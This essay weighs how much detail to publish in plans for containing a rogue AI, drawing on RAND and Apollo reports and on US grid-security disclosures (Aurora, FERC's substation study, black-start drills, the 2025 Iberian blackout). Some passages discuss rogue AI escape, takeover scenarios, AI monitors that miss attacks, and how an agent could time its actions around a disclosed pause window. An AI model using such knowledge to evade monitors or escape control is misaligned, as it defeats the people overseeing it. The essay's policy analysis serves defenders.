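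Vermeer's pessimistic findings seem to reduce this danger, since some of the obstacles he describes would also discourage an attacker from trying to shut down the internet. An attacker, like a defender, would need control of many organisations at once to disrupt traffic worldwide, and Vermeer notes that monitoring systems would detect such large disturbances and probably start to reverse them.

But a measure that would not stop a rogue AI could still do serious harm in an attacker's hands. Vermeer calls a measure unreliable if a capable AI could survive it, whereas a terrorist may be satisfied with an expensive and frightening outage. An action that halved internet traffic in one region for a day would fail to contain the AI, which would carry on elsewhere, but it could be very effective sabotage. Vermeer considers complete disconnection impossible but says that serious disruption would take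 much less. Gruetzemacher, writing from the defender's side, also observes that disruption does not require a complete global shutdown.

Some of Vermeer's options also need official authority that a criminal lacks, because they rely on the US government taking control of companies. He also considers what would happen if someone broke into a trusted system instead. This might interest a US planner because some operators are outside American jurisdiction, but those passages are also the easiest for an outsider to adapt.

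The paper probably gives most attackers little extra help, because its sources were public and it doesn't include instructions. Its conclusions are worth publishing. The named sites and the comparison of ways to compromise shared systems are harder to justify, because the paper would have been almost as useful to planners without them.

### Whether anyone reviewed the paper for misuse

Vermeer thanks 14 RAND colleagues by name for their comments, along with two peer reviewers, including Gruetzemacher. He doesn't say whether any of them considered how an attacker might use the paper. RAND's general statements don't settle the question either. On its page for *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), RAND says peer review is meant to ensure "research quality and objectivity". In the report by Smith and colleagues,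 it says it is committed to publishing its findings openly.

RAND may well have checked the paper for sensitive material without saying so. It has worked on nuclear strategy for decades and must have faced similar decisions many times. Vermeer also consulted at least 16 readers, more than Brian Wang's advice in the forum discussion requires. But consulting readers protects against misuse only if they consider that danger. Someone who reviews a paper on stopping AI will naturally ask whether the measures would stop an AI, but may never think about a saboteur with no interest in AI. A short statement on why the details were safe to publish would have shown that someone had considered the risk.

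### The exercise in which officials asked for a list

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which Smith and colleagues described in October 2025, shows what decision-makers would want from a plan. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are now taking over factories. The exercise had 50 players across four two-hour runs, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

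Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted to know which vulnerable infrastructure to unplug first and how to do it before the AI reached it. This is the most dangerous information to publish. The players did not have it, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's public list of critical infrastructure sectors. Such a list is safe to publish because it is so general, but that also makes it useless in an emergency. An official could learn from it that energy is a critical sector, but not which plant to disconnect.

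The players also wanted ways to shut down particular systems instead of all of them, and thought this would require close cooperation with the companies, some of them foreign, that build and operate the machines. In two of the runs, players worried that security and civil rights could suffer if manufacturers put shutdown switches in large numbers of products. The players wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis, and indicated that the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities for one.

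Much of their debate was about who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they favoured a forceful response, but if a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard, so they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. A government can safely announce most such steps, because they do not reveal whom it suspects.

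Smith and colleagues published the questions without answering them. Congress could use their report to decide what to commission. An attacker could learn from it that the players thought the country was unprepared. A hostile state might find that encouraging, but it could not use the report to choose a target.

### How much detail the other plans need

The RAND preparedness report by Somani and colleagues, from July 2025, mostly concerns institutions. It recommends a shared definition of loss of control, common tests for warning signs, reporting channels, whistleblower protection and regular training. It found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies would have to agree on such thresholds, which is hard to do in secret, though they might keep some of the technical warning signs private so that an AI could not learn to avoid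 them. The report gives much less detail on containment. It says developers should prepare "rapid and flexible" measures, but doesn't describe them in enough detail for a developer to carry out a shutdown.

In November 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The playbook plots 12 scenarios by how severe they are and how hard it would be to stop the harm, then divides loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" does some damage but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

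Most of the practical advice in the published plans is about limiting an AI system before anything goes wrong. An organisation should consider where it uses the system, what the system could affect from there, and what it has permission to do, and then grant only the permissions the task requires. This advice is well suited to publication because each organisation can apply it to its own systems without telling outsiders what it found.

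Stix and colleagues also want organisations to study how a failure in one system could spread to others. The recommendation itself is harmless, but a company that followed it carefully would produce a document showing how to start a chain of failures. The playbook calls for emergency response plans that are wide-reaching and easy to carry out, but others would have to write them.

Gruetzemacher comes closest to a general theory of when to use each measure. His May 2026 framework sorts containment measures into three classes: those confined to one data centre (Class 0), restrictions on cloud regions and networks (Class 1), and emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure (Class 2). As a rule, no one should use a measure until the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measure would cause. He also says that automatic circuit-breakers can act first in an accident, with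 people investigating afterwards, but that officials should authorise each step against a hostile AI.

The principle of proportionality is safe to publish, so a parliament could debate these rules in public and write them into law. But applying them requires producing information that would help an attacker. Before ordering a Class 1 shutdown, an official would need an estimate of the damage it would do, so her staff would have to work out which hospitals, factories and water systems depend on the network. An attacker could use that analysis to see which outages would hurt most.

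Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between his classes are unclear and that a practical version would need much more work. He also describes a brief period just after a capable AI escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify. If officials spent that period getting clearance for the engineers who had to act, they might lose their best chance to stop it.

Another kind of plan avoids much of this difficulty. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, point out that even a superintelligent AI would be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. A safeguard that relies on these limits could still work after the AI has read about it, and so meet Kerckhoffs's standard.

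The table shows how a planner might divide the main recommendations. The division is an interpretation, and none of the authors proposed it.

| Recommendation | Source | What can be public | What a working plan needs in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree when an incident becomes an emergency | Somani and colleagues | Definitions, thresholds and reporting duties | Some of the signals that monitors look for |
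| Limit what AI systems are allowed to do | Stix and colleagues | The rule and the reasons for it | Records of which systems can reach critical equipment |
| Match the shutdown to the threat | Gruetzemacher | The classes and who may authorise each one | Damage estimates and switching instructions |
| Decide what to unplug first | Smith and colleagues | Broad sectors and the need for a list | The list itself |
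| Coordinate with other countries in advance | Vermeer | The agreement and each country's general role | Ways to verify an order and the timing of joint action |

### What governments and companies have disclosed

China has published more of a framework than most countries. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. The standards committee's guide of September 2025 sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divides the response into four phases, from prevention to reconstruction.

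This framework is mostly administrative. It sets out how AI companies should classify an incident and identify the stage of their response. According to Zhang and colleagues, Chinese regulation still deals mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and much of the technical work on emergencies remains to be done.

Western rules have focused on making companies report incidents. Zhang and colleagues describe a California law that requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a New York law that allows 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Officials should therefore hear about an emergency, but the rules don't specify what they would then shut down.

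US leaders have offered reassurance without much detail. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying that people would "always have something to stop" dangerous AI systems, and "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Axios points out that no such button exists, because powerful AI systems run on many computers at once. Outsiders cannot tell from Trump's remarks whether there is a plan behind them.

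AI companies have been more specific about how they would stop their own systems. OpenAI told Axios that an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and that staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Customers and regulators can hold the company to that promise, but an AI agent with this information could also estimate how long it had before staff paused it.

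Anthropic disclosed how often its monitoring failed in a test of 40 simulated attacks, each tried ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's defences and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. The failure rate helps the public judge how far to trust the monitor, and an attacker could not learn from it alone which methods would get through.

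Nobody outside government can say how much planning remains secret. Vermeer told Vox that he was concerned by the lack of planning he saw from governments around the world, and the players in RAND's 2025 exercise thought that the US had no adequate plan. Some of the players had held senior posts, which gives their opinion some weight. But RAND intended to publish the exercise's findings, so anyone who knew of a classified plan could not have mentioned it.

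The US has kept at least one emergency shutdown procedure secret, the one for mobile networks, so it could also have a secret plan for AI. Gruetzemacher suspects that plans for a national loss of infrastructure may be weak, judging by the government's record with its secret plans for surviving a nuclear war. A government could address some of these doubts without naming any site by publishing who is authorized to order a shutdown and when officials last rehearsed one.

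## Grid weaknesses revealed by a government test and a leaked study

A government that planned to cut power to a rogue AI would have to tell grid operators about weaknesses in their own equipment. The United States has faced that problem twice, in cases unrelated to AI. In 2007 officials gave power companies a restricted warning about cyberattacks on generators, and more than a year later most of the companies that regulators audited had not followed it. In 2013 officials showed companies an analysis of the country's most important substations, and within a year a newspaper had published its main finding.

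### The Aurora test and the first warnings

In March 2007 engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used a cyberattack to make a diesel generator smoke and seize up. The test, known as Aurora, showed that an intruder could do physical damage through a computer. Repairing such damage at a power plant might take months.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) at first told very few people about the weakness. According to Security Management's *Slow Going in Utility Cybersecurity* (2009), DHS approached some industry leaders in February and in March briefed a committee of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry body that drafts the grid's reliability rules. Committee member Barry Lawson later testified that DHS had forbidden members to discuss the weakness with other utilities. Grid operators did not receive a technical advisory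 until June, and it was for official use only.

A DHS spokeswoman said that hurrying might have created a threat where none existed. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard, and the concern was reasonable while few outsiders had thought of the attack and officials were still working out what to advise. But DHS could not have warned everyone quickly anyway, because NERC had no system for alerting its members. NERC compiled a contact list of the roughly 1,800 owners, operators and users of the main grid only after Aurora. Officials preparing for an AI takeover could compile such a list in advance without revealing anything about their plan.

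### Why the utilities acted slowly

The advisory gave companies 60 days to take the most urgent measures and 180 days for the rest, but they were free to ignore it. NERC then asked each company only whether its work was complete, in progress or not being done.

Those answers were too vague for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that oversees the reliability of the grid. Its chairman told Congress that FERC had proposed to make companies report which facilities they were protecting, how and by when (Kelliher, 2008, *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resiliency and Security*). Trade associations worried about keeping this information confidential. Their concern was reasonable, because a national file of unfinished repairs would show an attacker which generators were still unprotected. FERC avoided a long dispute by asking companies for voluntary interviews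 instead.

Its staff interviewed more than 20 utilities, usually for six to eight hours each. None had ignored the advisory, but they had interpreted the threat and the recommended measures differently. All of them asked for more information about how the attack worked and how to prevent it.

By September 2008 FERC had audited 30 utilities and found that 23 had not complied. Congressman Rick Boucher reported the result at the hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cybersecurity Threats* (2008). One company had given itself ten years to finish. NERC took more than three years after the test to require protection against Aurora, according to SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw*.

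Secrecy explains only part of this delay. Engineers cannot reliably fix a problem they do not understand, and the interviews are good evidence that the restricted advisory left them unsure what the problem was. But another of the audited utilities had never changed the default user names and passwords on its control computers, which required no secret information. Boucher concluded that self-interest alone was not enough to make companies act. Some may also have distrusted the remedy. Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political*, by a critic of the industry, mentions that the Defense Department was backing trials at two utilities to show that the protective equipment would not make the power supply less reliable.

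A binding rule might have worked faster, but writing one would have exposed the weakness. NERC drafts its rules in public and puts them to an industry vote. Its first set of cybersecurity rules took about three years. Kelliher warned that even the 60-day emergency procedure would widely publicise the weakness and its possible remedies before companies had made the repairs. He asked Congress to let FERC impose temporary rules when an intelligence or national security agency identified a threat, and suggested that FERC might also need power to keep some information confidential.

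His proposal would suit the part of a takeover plan that concerns a few power companies supplying large data centres. It would not apply to the hospitals and food distributors that would have to cope with the resulting blackout, because FERC does not regulate them.

### What the leaks about Aurora changed

Later in 2007 someone leaked a video of the test to the press. Viewers could see the generator fail, but the exact nature of the attack remained secret. The video made the danger easy for politicians to understand, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on Aurora that October. Congress considered giving FERC stronger powers in 2008 but did not act that year. At a later hearing, published as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 112-40*, Senator Lisa Murkowski said that the experiment had "put us all on notice".

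A government could release such a demonstration deliberately to persuade the people who have to pay for protection that the danger is real. A film of the damage can do this without showing how to cause it, but it still gives attackers the idea. This was a significant drawback for Aurora, since many people had not known that software could destroy a large machine.

DHS itself mistakenly released far more in 2014. MuckRock, which files public-records requests, had asked for documents about Operation Aurora, a series of cyberattacks on Google and other companies in 2009. Threatpost reported that the department sent documents about the generator test instead. According to SecurityWeek, MuckRock made the request on May 17 and received some 840 pages on July 3, none of them about the attacks. Many of the pages were old weekly reports. DHS declined to comment.

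Most of this material probably gave attackers little help. Control Global's *Aurora and DHS* called the vast majority of the documents uninteresting, "but unfortunately not all". MuckRock had posted them online, so DHS could no longer control who read the sensitive pages. The department had restricted information about Aurora for seven years while utilities asked for more, then released documents to the public because two unrelated subjects shared a name. Plans for stopping an AI takeover that must stay secret for many years face the same risk that officials will release them without recognising what they contain.

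### The study of critical substations

Substations connect power lines and change the voltage of electricity. Losing one can push power onto other lines and overload them, so a few substations may matter far more than the rest.

In February or March 2013, Jon Wellinghoff, then FERC's chairman, told his staff to identify the most critical substations and simulate what would happen if they failed. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), he said he wanted to check two earlier reports, from 1981 and 2012, which had found the government unprepared for a long electrical emergency.

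Secrecy had already delayed the second of these reports. The National Academy of Sciences had written it for public release in 2007, but DHS classified the whole document over its authors' objections. Most of it came out only in November 2012, as Aftergood (2012) recounts in *Academy Report on Electric Grid Withheld for Five Years*. FERC began its modelling within about four months. An earlier release might have led to an earlier study, though a different chairman might have done nothing with the report.

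In April 2013, someone fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. Wellinghoff called the shooting terrorism, but the FBI repeatedly said that it had found no indications of that, according to an Associated Press story in the Durango Herald. Between June and October, Wellinghoff and his staff presented the study to power companies, federal officials and congressional staff. Medill's *Senators fret over security of electric grid* (2014) describes these briefings as a response to Metcalf. The shooting may well have made them more urgent, but it did not prompt FERC's study, because the modelling had already begun.

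In March 2014, The Wall Street Journal reported the main finding, that the whole country could lose power for weeks or months if saboteurs disabled nine substations. The newspaper did not name the substations.

### How FERC handled the study

In April 2014 Gregory Friedman, the Department of Energy's inspector general, sent FERC an urgent alert titled *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information*. Specialists in the department had told him that FERC should have classified at least one presentation about the grid. His full report of January 2015 called FERC's controls on such information "severely lacking". Staff had labelled versions of the study inconsistently and had not always locked them away. Someone had taken a personal laptop and a portable device containing parts of it out of the building without authorisation. At least four times between July 2013 and April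 2014, officials had questioned or discussed whether the study might be classified, but FERC did not seek a formal decision until July 2014.

FERC tried to limit who saw the study. Friedman's office received 106 signed nondisclosure agreements, 103 of them from people in the industry. But some of the federal and congressional officials who saw the study had not signed one, and witnesses disagreed about whether FERC had handed out copies. The agreements also had little force. Friedman confirmed that people who had left the government or never worked for it apparently faced no penalty for disclosing such information.

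A senior official had suggested using generic simulations in the briefings, but Wellinghoff refused. He told investigators that he had always meant to share the study so that companies could improve their security. He denied releasing specific information but acknowledged discussing the general nature of the weaknesses with at least one journalist. His aim was sensible, since owners cannot protect a substation if nobody tells them it is critical. But each owner mainly needed to know about its own sites. FERC could have shown generic simulations to the whole industry and then told each company privately which of its substations were on the list.

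Officials did not classify the study because they feared that they could then no longer share it with companies, many of whose staff had no security clearance. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General replied that the government already had a programme for clearing private-sector staff and sharing secrets with them. Such a programme is useful only if the right people have clearance before an emergency begins, so the engineers who would disconnect a rogue AI could apply now.

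In August 2014 the Energy Department's classification officials contradicted the April alert by deciding that the study was unclassified. They also doubted its conclusions, which assumed, among other unlikely things, that protective systems would fail and that nobody could restore the lost substations. Even then, they wrote, parts of the grid would keep working as "islands of power".

The officials had relied partly on FERC's description of the scenarios as hypothetical. Friedman observed that with this description, FERC's staff had discredited a study they had spent months presenting as a serious warning. Both descriptions are hard to trust, because an agency has reason to stress a danger when it wants companies to spend money and to play it down when investigators ask whether it mishandled a secret. If FERC had published its methods and assumptions without the substations' names, outside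 engineers could have judged how much to trust the result.

### The physical security standard

On March 7, 2014, FERC ordered NERC to write a rule to protect the most critical parts of the grid from physical attack. FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) approved the resulting rule, CIP-014, on November 20, 2014. The rule applied to fewer than 500 of the country's more than 55,000 transmission substations, according to SecureIDNews' *New regulations put utilities on the clock for physical security improvements*. In July 2015, FERC approved a revision that removed the word "widespread" from the first requirement, according to Electric Reliability Blog's *FERC Approves Reliability Standard CIP-014-2* (2015).

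The leaked figure of nine substations probably did not prompt the order in early March. The press had first reported the Metcalf attack in February 2014, and that publicity explains the order at least as well. E&E News' *FERC moving to protect ‘sensitive’ information on the grid* reported that Cheryl LaFleur, then acting chairman, thought publishing such studies could "undercut the security of the grid".

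NERC produced this rule much faster than its first cybersecurity rules. The comparison is imperfect, because an attack had already shown that the danger was real and the rule covered far fewer sites. But the open process that worried Kelliher did less harm here. Everybody could understand that people might shoot at a substation, so companies could debate fences, guards and inspections without revealing a new kind of attack. They could also agree on how owners should protect their sites without publishing a list of those sites.

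A rule on preparing for an AI shutdown could follow the same pattern. Regulators could publicly require every large data centre to have a tested way to disconnect its power, while letting each operator keep its wiring diagrams and switching instructions confidential.

### Was the information public anyway?

Wellinghoff told investigators that he considered the substation study unclassified because his staff had drawn it from public sources. Control Global's critic made a similar argument about Aurora, writing that every first-year electrical engineering student learns about the phenomenon behind it. If they are right, secrecy did little to slow attackers and mostly hindered defenders.

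The claim about the study is doubtful, because the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that staff had used industry and FERC models of the grid, and FERC's model included company information that the agency normally protected. But the study could have been dangerous even if every fact in it had been public. A senior FERC official wrote that the analysis did not exist anywhere else and would serve as "a very nice road map to someone planning such attacks". Friedman's report makes the general point that officials can combine unclassified public information into something they ought to classify.

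The ranking could give an attacker information that a map does not. Anyone can find a substation on a map, but there are about 10^37 ways to choose nine out of 55,000. An engineer could rule out nearly all of them by ignoring the small substations, but even a shortlist of 100 leaves about 1.9 trillion combinations. To find the most damaging one, an attacker would need a good model of the grid or the results from someone who had one. The Wall Street Journal reported that such a combination might exist, but its article did not help readers find it.

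The argument about Aurora has a similar weakness. A student may learn the underlying physics without realising that an intruder could use it against a generator. Many people in the industry learned from the test both that the physics could be used this way and that the attack worked.

After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, federal agencies removed many maps and databases from their websites. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) summarises a study of whether such material would help someone attack important sites in the United States. The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and chose the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive geographical information.

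RAND's full report shows that the answer depended heavily on who assessed the data. Mapping experts at first thought that 493 of the datasets might be relevant to an attacker. After discussions with experts on how attackers choose and study targets, only 36, or just under 6% of the total, still seemed potentially useful. None contained information essential to an attacker. Only four were both useful and hard to replace from other sources, and agencies had already withdrawn or password-protected them.

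Baker and colleagues at RAND thought attackers would rather observe a site directly, read textbooks and trade journals, or talk to people who knew that type of facility. Attackers can also settle for a plan that is good enough, so if they cannot find out about one target, they can choose another or change their method. Hiding a map therefore does little by itself, although the team thought secrecy could strengthen physical protection.

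This is good evidence against removing ordinary maps, but it does not show that FERC's study was harmless. RAND's researchers made a key exception for information about weak points that are not obvious, and gave a choke point in a major power grid as an example. They also did not examine what someone could learn by combining data from different sources, which FERC's staff had done to find choke points.

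The survey was also done when searching the websites took several months. An AI system could now do much of that collecting quickly, so a published compilation would save its users less effort. But a government could no longer rely on the difficulty of gathering scattered facts to keep them safe, especially if the attacker is the AI itself.

The value of a ranking also depends on what the attacker wants. A small group that only wants a local blackout can pick any poorly guarded substation, so it gains little from knowing the nine best targets. Here the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe described would contain groups that want a national blackout and can attack several places at once, but lack the engineers to choose them. There may be few such groups, but one could do enormous damage. FERC therefore had good reason to share its general conclusion widely and show the list only to the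 owners.

### Did anyone use what was disclosed?

The official accounts of the two cases do not attribute any attack to the disclosures. The Metcalf shooting took place ten months before the media first mentioned FERC's study, so the attackers were able to choose and damage a substation without reading about the study in the press. E&E News still described the case as unsolved after the inspector general's 2015 report, so investigators could not ask the attackers what they had read.

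The lack of a known link between the disclosures and an attack is only weak evidence that they were harmless. An attacker might use a document years after its release and never reveal where the idea came from. An attack on a substation soon after the leak would not prove that the leak caused it either, since publicity about Metcalf could have inspired the attacker instead.

Court records of attacks on the grid could provide better evidence than RAND's hypothetical attackers, because police may recover a defendant's searches, messages and maps. But these records cover only people who were caught, and they may be less careful than other attackers. The records may also not show whether a defendant needed the information he found, which is the most important question. A prosecutor can use a map on a defendant's computer to show that he planned an attack, but does not have to prove that he would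 have failed without it.

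## Plans for restarting a power grid

Electricity companies plan how they would restart the grid after a total blackout, and an attacker could use such a plan to make a blackout last longer. But a restart involves so many organisations that a few trusted engineers cannot keep the plan to themselves. The US industry publishes its rules for restoration plans but keeps the plans themselves confidential. It also holds reviews and drills that give outsiders some idea of how well prepared it is.

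### What a black start depends on

Large power plants need electricity to start. If part of a grid fails, its operators can usually take that electricity from a neighbour. If they can't, they need a black start, which means restarting the grid from generators that need no outside electricity. *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) compares this to building a fire, with small diesel or gas generators as the kindling and large power plants as the logs.

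Operators send power from a small generator to a larger one along a "cranking path", a stretch of the network isolated for this purpose. They then add customers and generators gradually to keep voltage and frequency within safe limits. This creates an "island", a small working grid that they later join to others.

A restoration plan shows which generators can start without power from the grid, which routes the power will take and which customers will get it first. An outsider could not learn most of this by looking at the equipment, because a generator that contributes little on an ordinary day may be essential after a blackout. The leaked substation study was about how a national blackout could begin, and a restoration plan could help someone prolong one. Good plans reduce this danger by including alternative generators and routes.

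Many people still have to know their part. Generator crews must be ready to start up when needed, and local distributors must not reconnect more customers than the restarted section of the grid can supply. Nuclear plants need outside power to shut down safely. Operators of neighbouring grids have to agree when to reconnect, and all these people need telephones or radios that work without the grid.

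### Public rules and confidential plans

American companies wrote restoration plans voluntarily until August 2003, when a blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress then made reliability standards mandatory. FERC, the regulator, approved new versions of two of them in *System Restoration Reliability Standards* (2011), EOP-005 on restarting from black start generators and EOP-006 on coordinating restoration.

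EOP-005 requires every transmission operator, a company that runs part of the high-voltage network, to have a restoration plan. The plan must cover emergency conditions and the loss of vital telecommunications. A later version, NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, requires the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region, to approve the plan. It also applies to generator operators, and to any network owner or local distributor that the plan identifies. Anyone can read these requirements, but an outsider cannot use them to find a particular generator.

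US rules also protect critical energy infrastructure information, a category of engineering details that could help someone attack the grid. Companies and officials share them with people who need them for their work. A local distributor, for example, needs to know when to reconnect its customers and whom to call, but not the location of every black start generator in the region. This approach works fairly well for a restart because the same companies have the same jobs every year, so they can settle who needs which details long before a blackout.

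### Reviewing plans without naming the companies

In September 2014, staff from FERC, NERC and the regional bodies that help NERC enforce its standards began a joint review of nine companies' restoration plans. They read the plans and the computer simulations that tested them, questioned the companies' engineers and watched training exercises (FERC, 2016). They were not looking for violations to punish, and they agreed not to share a company's information outside the group reviewing that company. Every company they approached took part, and their report does not name any of them.

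The reviewers found most of the plans thorough and highly detailed, and made 15 recommendations. Three of them show how much they could say in public:

- All nine companies relied mainly on remote monitoring systems to find out the state of the grid after a disturbance. The reviewers wanted a study of how to restore power if those systems failed.
- Companies had to test their black start generators. The reviewers wanted to know whether practical tests could also show that a generator could energise the equipment that the plan relied on.
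- A company might assume that a supplier would replace damaged computers quickly, without having arranged it. Several systems might need the same supplier at once.

The first recommendation led to a further study, according to BIC Magazine's *FERC NERC issue report on grid restoration absent SCADA EMS*. Troutman's *FERC, NERC and Regional Entity Staff Issue Joint Report* describes a joint report on black start generators that the same organisations published in 2018.

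An attacker could guess from the 2016 report that many companies shared these weaknesses, but could not tell which company had which. Publication was easy to justify because the findings were much more useful to other transmission operators, who could check their own plans for the same faults. FERC also described good practices for them to copy, such as actually moving control of the grid to a backup site during a drill.

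However, because the companies were anonymous, customers could not find out whether their own supplier had a good plan, and politicians could not press a particular company to improve. The report is good evidence that some major operators had prepared carefully, but weaker evidence about the rest of the industry, because nine companies are a small sample.

The reviewers recommended that a trusted third party examine companies' plans for responding to cyberattacks and recovering from them. This is especially relevant to plans that must stay confidential, because an outside expert can find mistakes that a plan's writers missed, even if the plan is never made public.

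### Practising separate plans against the same invented attack

NERC's information-sharing centre holds GridEx, North America's largest grid security exercise, every two years. The organisers give all participants the same invented emergency, and each responds with its own plans. A company can therefore rehearse a confidential plan alongside hundreds of other organisations without showing it to them.

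The November 2023 exercise involved more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. Gas and telecommunications companies took part, as did the US and Canadian governments. The November 2025 exercise involved more than 370 organisations, according to APPA, an association of publicly owned utilities. It had two days of simulated attacks, followed by a discussion among senior participants. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) mentions a sporting event, drones and military threats in the scenario.

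NERC published its lessons from the 2025 exercise on March 2, 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reports two of them: military bases and the electricity industry should work out together how much reliable power critical defence sites need, and the regional coordinators should communicate better with the council that represents the industry to the government. An attacker would learn very little from either.

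The attendance figures show how many organisations practised but not how well they did. A company can quietly correct an embarrassing fault, which encourages honest practice but may keep other companies from learning about it. The public report depends on what participants tell the organisers. Like RAND's takeover exercise, GridEx tests decisions more than equipment.

### Building a small grid to attack

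DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, built its own small grid to test equipment. Its RADICS programme developed tools for a black start during a cyberattack. According to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*, the goal was to restore service within seven days of a major attack.

The test grid stood on Plum Island, an isolated government site off Long Island. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes miniature substations that used common equipment and settings like those of real companies. Teams of researchers and volunteers from utilities tried to restore power along a cranking path while a "red team" of skilled attackers interfered. Twelve private-sector organisations sent teams to the exercises over two years.

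DARPA invited Sobczak and other reporters to watch the exercise in November 2018. In the scenario, much of the US grid had been without power for a month, and backup batteries had run out. Two fictional utilities had to restart from nothing. On the first day, one of them received an order in the energy secretary's name to keep a particular building supplied with power no matter what. The organisers said only that the building was critical to national defence.

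At first, that utility did not trust its computers and sent workers to operate switches by hand. Ukrainian companies had done the same after a real cyberattack cut power to their customers in December 2015, and they restored it within hours. Walter Weiss, who managed the programme, explained that a cyberattack can "make the grid not tell you the truth". For example, an operator might leave an area dark because her screen wrongly showed that it already had power.

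Live testing revealed faults that the researchers had missed in the laboratory. Tim Yardley, who led the work on the test grid, said in the University of Illinois' *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* that some tools relied on assumptions that probably wouldn't hold in a real emergency. By the seventh and last exercise, in October 2020, staff from utilities and the National Guard were operating the tools themselves. Weiss thought this change was important because a tool that only its inventors could use would be useless in an emergency.

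DARPA called the final exercise proof that the tools could catch threats on the grid. The claim is plausible for the test grid, but DARPA was judging its own programme, and three miniature utilities are much simpler than a national network. The agency also acknowledged unsolved problems. For example, investigators had no good way to examine a grid device for signs of intrusion, and engineers who lost their control systems might spend weeks building computer models by hand. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* points out that nobody had attempted a real black start involving several utilities after a cyberattack.

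Because the grid was artificial, DARPA could attack live equipment in front of journalists without revealing any company's plan. The results still have to be handled with some care, since an attack that works on common equipment in a test may also work on that equipment elsewhere. DARPA's public account names the kinds of attacks and tools but leaves out the methods.

### What European grid operators published after a real blackout

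At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in the most severe European blackout for more than 20 years. Grid operators had to carry out a black start. The Portugal News (2026) reported that restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

Eleven days later ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, published a timeline of the restoration, including the failed attempts. Portugal's two plants with black start capability both failed at first. One succeeded more than three and a half hours after the blackout, and the other after nearly five hours. Spain re-energised part of its connection to France within about an hour, and Portugal recovered faster once a line connected it to Spain.

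Having several backup plants protects a grid less if the same conditions can stop all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two plants has a 20% chance of failing at its first attempt. If the failures are independent, both plants will fail 4% of the time, but a shared cause could raise that to nearly 20%. An operator elsewhere who read about the Portuguese failures would have good reason to test two plants under the same difficult conditions, even though those failures do not prove that there was a shared cause.

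The full reports covered much more than the timeline. A factual report of October 2025, 264 pages long according to WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E 'Factual Report'*, described the state of the grid, the failure and the restoration. The final report, published in March 2026, found no single cause. Voltage rose quickly and generators in Spain disconnected, which raised the voltage further. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary for journalists, explains that the automatic defences activated but could not stop this kind of failure. It also acknowledges that many generators' protection settings differed from the official requirements or did not suit the system's needs.

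The operators published partly because the law required an investigation. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that European rules call for an expert panel after a blackout this severe, and that the panel's final report must cover causes and recommendations. The panel had 49 members from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, and its leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian operators that the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E said the final report was meant to serve transparency, learning and continuous improvement, and left questions of liability to national authorities. Separating the technical investigation from blame probably made it easier for companies to admit mistakes.

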